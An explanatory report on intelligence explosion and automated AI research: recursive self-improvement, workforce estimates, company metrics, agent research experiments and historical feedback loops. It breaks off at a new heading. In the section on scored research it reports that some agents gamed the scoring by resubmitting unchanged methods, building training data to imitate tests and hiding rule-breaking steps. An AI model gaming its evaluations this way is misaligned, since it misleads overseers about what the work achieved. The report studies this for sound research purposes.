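# Intelligence explosion: what is known and unknown about fully automated AI research

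## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would fully automated AI research be?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more. Such a loop can run for a long time without speeding up progress much.

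AI research includes thinking up ideas, writing code, preparing data, running experiments, and training and testing models. People do this work today with a growing amount of help from AI. Full automation is the point at which AI systems do all of it and progress no longer needs human work. The leading AI companies are aiming for that point, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper by academics and company researchers. Reaching it would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because fully automated research could still be only a little faster than before.

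### One cycle of AI research

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by running the model on large amounts of data and gradually correcting it. Both training a model and using it afterward require computing power, or compute.

A cycle starts with an idea, such as a new training rule that might let a model learn the same amount from half the compute. A researcher writes the code, trains two small models, one with the old rule and one with the new, and compares them. Many ideas fail at this stage, before they have used much compute. If the new rule does better, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain at small scale may vanish at large scale. Other gains grow with scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when training uses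 a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little, so a researcher who tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

Ideas that survive go into the training run of a new flagship model, along with many others. The run can last three months or more. Staff watch it, catch faults as they appear and keep thousands of chips working. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of research tasks by an organisation that studies AI trends, lists these jobs separately from designing the experiment or writing its code. The company then tests what the new model can do and how it behaves. Its own researchers are among the model's first users. They use it to write code and to propose or run experiments for its successor, which starts the cycle again.

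Some improvements don't need a long training run. Post-training, the further training of an existing model for particular kinds of task, takes much less time, so a company can do several rounds of it in the time one long run takes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments, which include any training that did not directly shape a public product. An automated researcher would need those experiments too, unless it could learn the same things with less testing.

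Much of this work aims to raise algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. They report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. A company can use such a gain to train an equally capable model more cheaply, or a more capable model on the same chips.

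### Software, chips and factories

The cycle above consists entirely of software work, but it runs on chips that have to be designed and made. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI would improve algorithms, data, post-training and methods for using a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, AI would do the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories.

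The loops differ most in their delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a better chip design into an existing factory and producing enough chips to matter takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. An improvement in software can therefore feed back into research several times before an improvement in chips does so once.

Forethought also expects the software loop to be automated first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies can generate training data for it and observe their own workflows. Chip research relies more on know-how that experts pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production would need advanced robotics, where progress has been slower.

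*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 news report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres and its expectation that the number will double roughly every nine months. But that growth comes from factories and building projects already under way, and a more capable model can do little to speed it up within a single software cycle. Most analysts, including Chan and colleagues, therefore ask first what would happen if software improved while the stock of chips stayed about the same. Even if the software feedback loop is too weak to cause acceleration alone, its effect adds to that of the chip loop, so the two together might cause it, though with longer delays.

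### Good's argument of 1965

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good had already made this argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur".

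Good uses "unquestionably" and "clearly" where he should give an argument. Even if we accept his reasoning up to the point where a machine designs a better machine, he doesn't establish how long the next design would take.

Suppose the first such machine needs twelve months to design a successor, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer. If each improvement is one and a half times as hard as the one before, the second design takes nine months, the third just under seven, and the fourth about five. If each is twice as hard, every design takes twelve months. If each is three times as hard, the second design takes eighteen months, the third twenty-seven, and the fourth more than three years. Every machine designs a better one in all three cases, as Good requires, but an explosion occurs only in the first, where difficulty rises more slowly than speed.

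Each further improvement takes more research effort than the last because people find the easy ones first, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Whether diminishing returns in AI research are mild or harsh is an empirical question. Researchers usually measure this with a ratio called the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for automated research to accelerate.

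Another gap in Good's argument is that he counts machine design among the intellectual activities, but it also requires experiments. These need training data, chips and time, which thinking alone does not supply. Cunningham and colleagues reply to Good that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input other than intelligence becomes the bottleneck.

### What counts as an explosion

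Current authors use "intelligence explosion" for rather different events. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is the sense that matters to a government wondering how long it has to react, but it is loose. It depends on what counts as a "year of progress", and the same event might look like a hundredfold gain in efficiency and a modest gain in what the systems can do. Chan and colleagues leave a precise test for future work.

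Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, reserving the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In the mild case above, each design takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the total of twelve months, nine, just under seven and so on never exceeds forty-eight months. An unlimited number of generations fits into four years, at the end of which the equation gives an infinite ability. No real machine will reach that point, because some problems have to be solved one after another, as Chan and colleagues remark of such models, and hardware can only run so fast. The strict definition is therefore more useful for classifying equations than for describing what might happen in the 2030s. If the same series stopped after eight generations, it would fail the strict test. But a new generation would by then take about five weeks, compared with a year for the first,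 and Chan and colleagues would presumably call that an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as a separate concept, defined by the source of the speed-up, not its size. It occurs when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. If AI's own contribution raised the pace of progress by 2% a year, that would qualify, though it would be too slow to be called an explosion. The definition excludes rapid progress that a company achieves by buying more and more chips.

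Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion, as they define it. However, when AI takes over the last research tasks, the effective workforce could jump from thousands to millions, and that jump alone might compress years of progress into months before the feedback loop had completed one cycle. Whether to call this self-sustaining acceleration or a one-off gain is partly a choice of words, but the distinction matters for forecasts because a one-off gain does not repeat.

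### Work that AI could do and work that it does

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between research being automatable and being automated. Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the work, because companies adopt new methods slowly or because regulators insist on human involvement. Laboratory tests can therefore provide evidence about whether research is automatable, but only evidence from inside the companies can show that it has been automated.

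Epoch AI's catalogue makes the distinction more precise. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand jobs in the US economy into tasks, and it divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does all of it with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Full automation means a 5 on every task that research still needs. A company with a 4 on every task would have extremely capable systems, but the pace of its research would still be limited by how fast people could approve the results.

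The ratings are the compilers' own judgement, and the list describes research as humans do it. AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo summarising findings for colleagues, and they may make progress in ways unlike anything on the list.

AI is also unlikely to automate all research tasks at once. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their jobs for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, which is consistent with that judgment, but a high share of code is weak evidence of who decides which experiments to run.

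### How large would the workforce be?

Suppose that AI could do all of it, and at the level of an expert. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers this would be worth by dividing the text that one company's chips can produce in a day by the text that goes into a day of research. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone, they reckon, has enough compute for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. For a day of research they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Wijk and colleagues compared models with human experts. On runs of up to eight hours the models put out 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average, half a million. So:

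10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That makes twenty million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in their estimate of the tokens needed for one day of a researcher's work, which gives a range of two million to two hundred million. Frontier AI companies employ roughly ten thousand people in total, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, so even the low estimate is two hundred automated researchers per current employee.

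The figure assumes, as Chan and colleagues state, that an expert-level system would need about as much compute per token as today's systems do. If it needed ten times as much, the workforce would be a tenth the size, and the margin they give does not cover this. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's compute for running models, which leaves none for paying customers. Finally, it counts tokens rather than results, and a model can write half a million tokens on a research problem without solving it.

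Chan and colleagues took the method from that same Epoch AI piece, published in October 2025. Its estimates of how many human workers GPT-5 equals vary widely with the conversion used. Epoch AI put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, a working day comes to 240,000 tokens, and GPT-5 equals 80 million workers. A conversion based on the tokens GPT-5 spent on software tasks of known length gives 2.4 to 24 million. An older approach, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and warned that this covered only the tasks that AI could already do.

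The hardware has grown since then. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the chips due over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, defined as continuously working copies of today's most capable models. Their estimate covers all kinds of work across the whole industry, and it counts hours worked without adjusting for quality.

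Going from a headcount to a rate of progress is harder still. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the experimental compute that thousands of people use now, and they would get in each other's way. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the ability to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results may limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve. The estimate makes it plausible that research labour would stop being scarce, but it doesn't show how much additional labour alone could achieve.

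### How it could turn out

Progress might slow after an early gain from the automated workforce. The difficulty of finding new ideas would grow faster than the workforce's ability to find them, so each advance would take longer than the last.

Progress might also hold steady, with the same proportional gain each year. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with fixed outside inputs does this only if rising ability exactly offsets rising difficulty. A weaker loop could still keep an even pace as long as companies kept adding chips.

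Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst a growth spurt. AI may be very good at improving one part of the training process and poor at improving another. If the two parts use equal amounts of compute and AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that part ends up needing no compute at all. A burst could also be far bigger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI very quickly raises software efficiency about a thousandfold before the software loop slows down and further progress depends on chips and factories.

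In a long acceleration, the pace would keep rising through many such gains. It would also end eventually, because computation has physical limits. Whether progress comes as a burst or a long acceleration depends on how much today's systems can improve before reaching those limits.

These outcomes might be hard to tell apart for the first few months. Forethought expects some speed-up when a loop first becomes automatic, even if the loop is too weak to sustain that speed-up, so a very fast year after full automation would be compatible with a fade, a burst or a long acceleration.

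## What happens today when AI systems run research on their own?

AI systems can already do most of the engineering in a research project with little help, and they do well when a program can score their results. But they failed the most direct test so far on open questions, where someone has to judge whether the answer is any good.

That test comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so no AI system could look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far a developer can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

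They gave each question to an agent, which is a model connected to software tools so that it can work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own running costs, further credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge in detail whether the agents had made progress.

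They rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the one on tables 1, a "strong reject". David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, called the experiments and methods in the first paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

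The engineering went much better. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, add the sixth day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions before the test, and nine of the eleven who answered this point wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators also put the chance of a "weak accept" or better at 30%, which was, if anything, too hopeful about the research.

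### How the agents failed

Both agents began with sensible ideas, which the original researchers said resembled their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on most of these ideas too quickly. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five, when its first attempt gave some positive results. The tables agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. Because the agents tried their most ambitious idea first, giving up quickly left them with their weakest one.

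A good researcher might notice the mistake later and start again. The agents had plenty of prompting to do so, because they could send drafts to a copy of the model acting as a referee and to outside AI reviewing tools. The AI referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, including the complaint about hand-picked examples, but listed them among many trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When its detectors failed, the tables agent changed its goal and argued that no such detector could exist.

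Both agents also finished with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents had little sense of how much they could do in an hour, because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly. The researchers doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, since the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of experiments, not the number.

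To check whether one model or its software was to blame, they repeated the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with almost a hundred hours left. It found a realistic data set, which the earlier agent had mostly done without, but it still made no new contribution.

The study is small, with two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These problems would matter more if the papers had been borderline. A more serious problem is that the test may not measure what an AI company needs. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure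 instead. A company could split a project into smaller pieces and have people choose between them. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the companies' progress depends on open questions of this kind.

### Research with a score attached

The agents' results look very different when the goal is a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Opus 4.8, for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, such as deceiving users or giving in to a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents worked in parallel to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an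 hour on one chip, and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each agent had to improve on three to five tests at once. Its overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, calculated by multiplying them together and taking the root that matches the number of tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

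For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so the success depended partly on how well people had designed the scoring.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 that the evaluator had scored. For three of the behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the human results were easy to beat there. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.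 The experiment shows that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

Even when agents' work is scored, someone has to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules.

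In a further trial, agents running on another Claude model, Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 itself. Using about 2,400 training examples, they brought its scores on the ten behaviours close to those of the released version. The agents were helping to build a leading AI model, as recursive self-improvement requires, but people had chosen the problems and the tests, and the ten behaviours are only part of alignment.

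Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

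The same article describes a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and asked to make it run as fast as possible. A timer measures the speedup, and fixed checks make sure the code still works. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

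Anthropic warns against reading this as a 52-fold speed-up in real training. The figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from a company's main training code. The comparison between models is more informative. On a fixed task with a clear measure of success, Claude went from roughly a skilled person's level to far beyond it in under a year.

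### A paper that passed peer review

A program can't decide whether a research paper is worth publishing, so some developers have sent AI-written papers to human referees. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. The referees did not know who had written the papers, and one paper scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. They described the system in *Nature* in March 2026.

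Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. Peer review is also noisy. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Because AI-written papers cost little to produce, a developer can also submit several and hope that one gets in by luck. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed all three of their submissions, which makes their result more credible than if they had reported only the success, but only one paper was accepted, and only at a workshop. That result is compatible with the later rejections by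 Kirgis's reviewers, who applied a higher standard and knew the questions far better.

Automated research that nobody can score carries a further risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such work may look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper is about safety research, where a company might wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. The same problem would affect any automated research that relied on judgment to separate good results from bad ones.

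### What the companies measure

Most AI research at the leading companies happens out of public view, so outsiders depend on the companies' own figures. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, at which people direct the AI closely, and none had reached level 5.

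*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The 26% figure therefore depends on a Claude model's judgment of how much Claude did. If the grader misjudged who made the important decisions, it would put work on the wrong side of the line between levels 3 and 4, which would change the figure.

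OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

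An agent that needs one correction in a day's work may still save its user most of the day, so the intervention figure is compatible with a large gain in productivity. But because people still have to intervene, the work isn't fully automated. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

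By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by someone in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that succeeds in the same time.

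To measure judgment more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher's next step led to an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, so Claude seems to be getting better at spotting researchers' mistakes. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

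No one has independently checked either company's headline figure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as its own staff.

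METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, set a limited precedent for such a review when it examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Claude.

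### Faster, but less than twice as fast

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Anthropic's other figures are higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that this figure is somewhat too high as well.

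AI that makes coding eight times faster could still make a whole project less than twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code. The five weeks of coding shrink to a little over four days, but the other five weeks remain, so the project takes about 5.6 weeks, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

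Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagree about how close Anthropic is to doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, or a fortyfold gain if the current one is fourfold, as the survey estimated. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making researchers forty times faster would far more than double progress. Redwood guesses that making them five times faster would be enough to double it.

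If Redwood Research is right, a real fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled Anthropic's speed of progress. In that case, either the staff are overestimating their gains or the company is underestimating its progress. Overestimates are plausible, since METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. But Anthropic's statement about twofold acceleration is also a judgment, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI.

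### From hours to months

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon to predict how these abilities will develop. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model takes.

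Anthropic reports that its best models had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half in March 2025, and 12 hours in March 2026. The horizon grew eightfold in the last year, doubling every four months. Chan and colleagues estimate that it has recently doubled about every three months, compared with about every seven months before 2024. They tentatively conclude that by mid-2028, AI systems could complete research projects that take people several months.

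The forecast depends heavily on which pace continues. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, and counting a working month as 170 hours, the trend would lead to these lengths by June 2028:

| Horizon doubles every | Growth over 27 months | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 14 times | about 1 working month |
| 4 months | about 108 times | 7 to 8 working months |
| 3 months | 512 times | about 3 working years |

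So the forecast holds at either of the recent rates but not at the older one. Success half the time is also far from full automation. Someone has to notice when an attempt at a months-long project fails, and for open questions there may be no automatic way to detect the failure.

AI systems are also reaching the limit of what current tasks can measure. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and described this as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the result depends on a few of the longest ones, and one more success or failure can change it substantially. Better measurements require longer tasks, but timing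 a skilled person on a month-long task means paying them for a month.

The rejections of the NeurIPS papers partly fit the trend. A model with even odds of completing a 12- or 16-hour task would rarely complete a project that took its human authors months, so later models might succeed simply because their horizons are longer. But the agents made their worst mistakes early, when they dropped promising ideas after a few hours of testing. If those mistakes come from poor judgment about open questions, longer horizons on software tasks might not prevent them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, which should help distinguish the two explanations.

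## Has anything like it happened before?

No AI system has done the whole of AI research, so nobody has data on what happens next. Forecasters look to older feedback loops, in which a product helped to make more or better versions of itself. The human population grew faster and faster for most of its history. Computer chips, which engineers design on computers, improved at a steady rate for decades. Neither loop works quite as automated AI research would, and the differences affect what we can infer from each.

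### A million years of population growth

Inventing something takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. Through most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, some of whom invented more technology.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population, and that population rises to whatever number current technology can feed. It follows that

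population growth rate = constant × population

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In Kremer's equation, each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third takes 250, and all later doublings happen within 2,000 years of the start.

No real population could keep that up, but the historical estimates follow the equation surprisingly well. By Kremer's figures, the world's population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, by 0.073% a year until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. A population doubles in about 95,000 years at the first of these rates and in 35 years at the last.

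In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated the trend in world population in a *Science* paper whose title gave the day it would reach infinity: Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within the decade and then fell. Kremer argues that technology eventually raised incomes as well as population, and that richer people had fewer children. New ideas still increased wealth, but the extra wealth no longer led to more people, so the acceleration stopped. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosive equation can describe a process well over a very large range before some limit takes over.

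Population and technology might have risen together for other reasons, so Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by land area and so, presumably, by initial population. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 24.

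The comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it underestimated the population density of the Americas in 1500, giving about 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the historical estimate. The oldest population figures are also weak. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) points out that they never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and come without citations to other sources. But Kremer found the same relationship in data from 200 BC onward, so his result does not depend on the oldest figures.

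Kremer's population history is the best evidence that a feedback loop can accelerate for a very long time if it increases the number of inventors. That loop ran slowly, partly because raising and educating an inventor takes about twenty years. An AI company could copy a trained model as fast as it found chips to run it on. The company could also stop the acceleration by using the extra capacity to serve paying customers instead of for research, much as parents did when they stopped using extra income to raise more children.

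### Was the industrial revolution a jump?

Hanson reads the same history as a series of sudden jumps. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes abrupt transitions between economic eras, each with a drastic rise in the growth rate. In a passage quoted in the blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), he counts perhaps five eras: the universe, brains, hunting, farming and industry. Within each era, the quantity that was growing doubled at fixed intervals, and each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last.

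An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Another jump in growth as large as the earlier ones would shorten that to between five weeks and five months. However, Hanson's series also includes the growth of the universe and of brains, which are not economies. Without them he has only two transitions, to farming and to industry, which are too few to show that a third is due or how large it would be.

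The data don't clearly show that the industrial revolution was a jump in growth. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full series, but he did find one when he left out the years after 1960. The industrial revolution may have started a new kind of growth, or it may have continued an acceleration that was already thousands of years old.

The industrial revolution had its own feedback loop. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools. Machines also took over an enormous amount of human work, as AI might, but this was mostly physical labor and handicraft. People still did the inventing, and the world population they came from grew by less than 1% a year throughout the nineteenth century.

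### Better chips, and more people to design them

Chip design looks more like AI research. Each generation of chips runs the software that engineers use to design the next, and AI now helps with the design. Computer scientists saw decades ago that this could lead to an explosion. According to Ord, Solomonoff in 1985 and Moravec later modelled what would happen if AI labour sped up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

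Up to now the chip loop has produced steady growth at best. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of a highly educated worker to find how many researchers the money could hire (working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The number of researchers it could hire rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 6.8% a year.

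The 18-fold figure depends on which spending is counted. Narrower and broader definitions of chip research give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, but much of that reflects the company's growth from a tiny size in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. In the US economy as a whole, research effort grew 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat.

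Chip development is the strongest historical evidence that growing effort can yield only steady progress. By 2014 a chip carried more than a million times as many transistors as in 1971. Engineers still needed 18 times the effort to keep up the old pace, even with all that extra computing power to help them.

But the chip loop always depended on people. A faster computer speeds up the calculations in chip design but not the engineers' thinking.

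The same figures can support the opposite forecast. Research effort doubled about every ten years and transistor density about every two, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of density. If the workforce had grown as fast as the chips improved, instead of as fast as companies could hire, these figures imply that progress would have accelerated. That is a large assumption, since doubling the transistors on a chip is not the same as doubling the number of engineers, and economists' growth equations based on such data depend on how they treat this assumption. Bloom and colleagues establish that ideas get harder to find. They cannot show whether this would prevent acceleration if the workforce grew with its own results, because no industry they studied had such a workforce.

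### Programs that taught themselves to play

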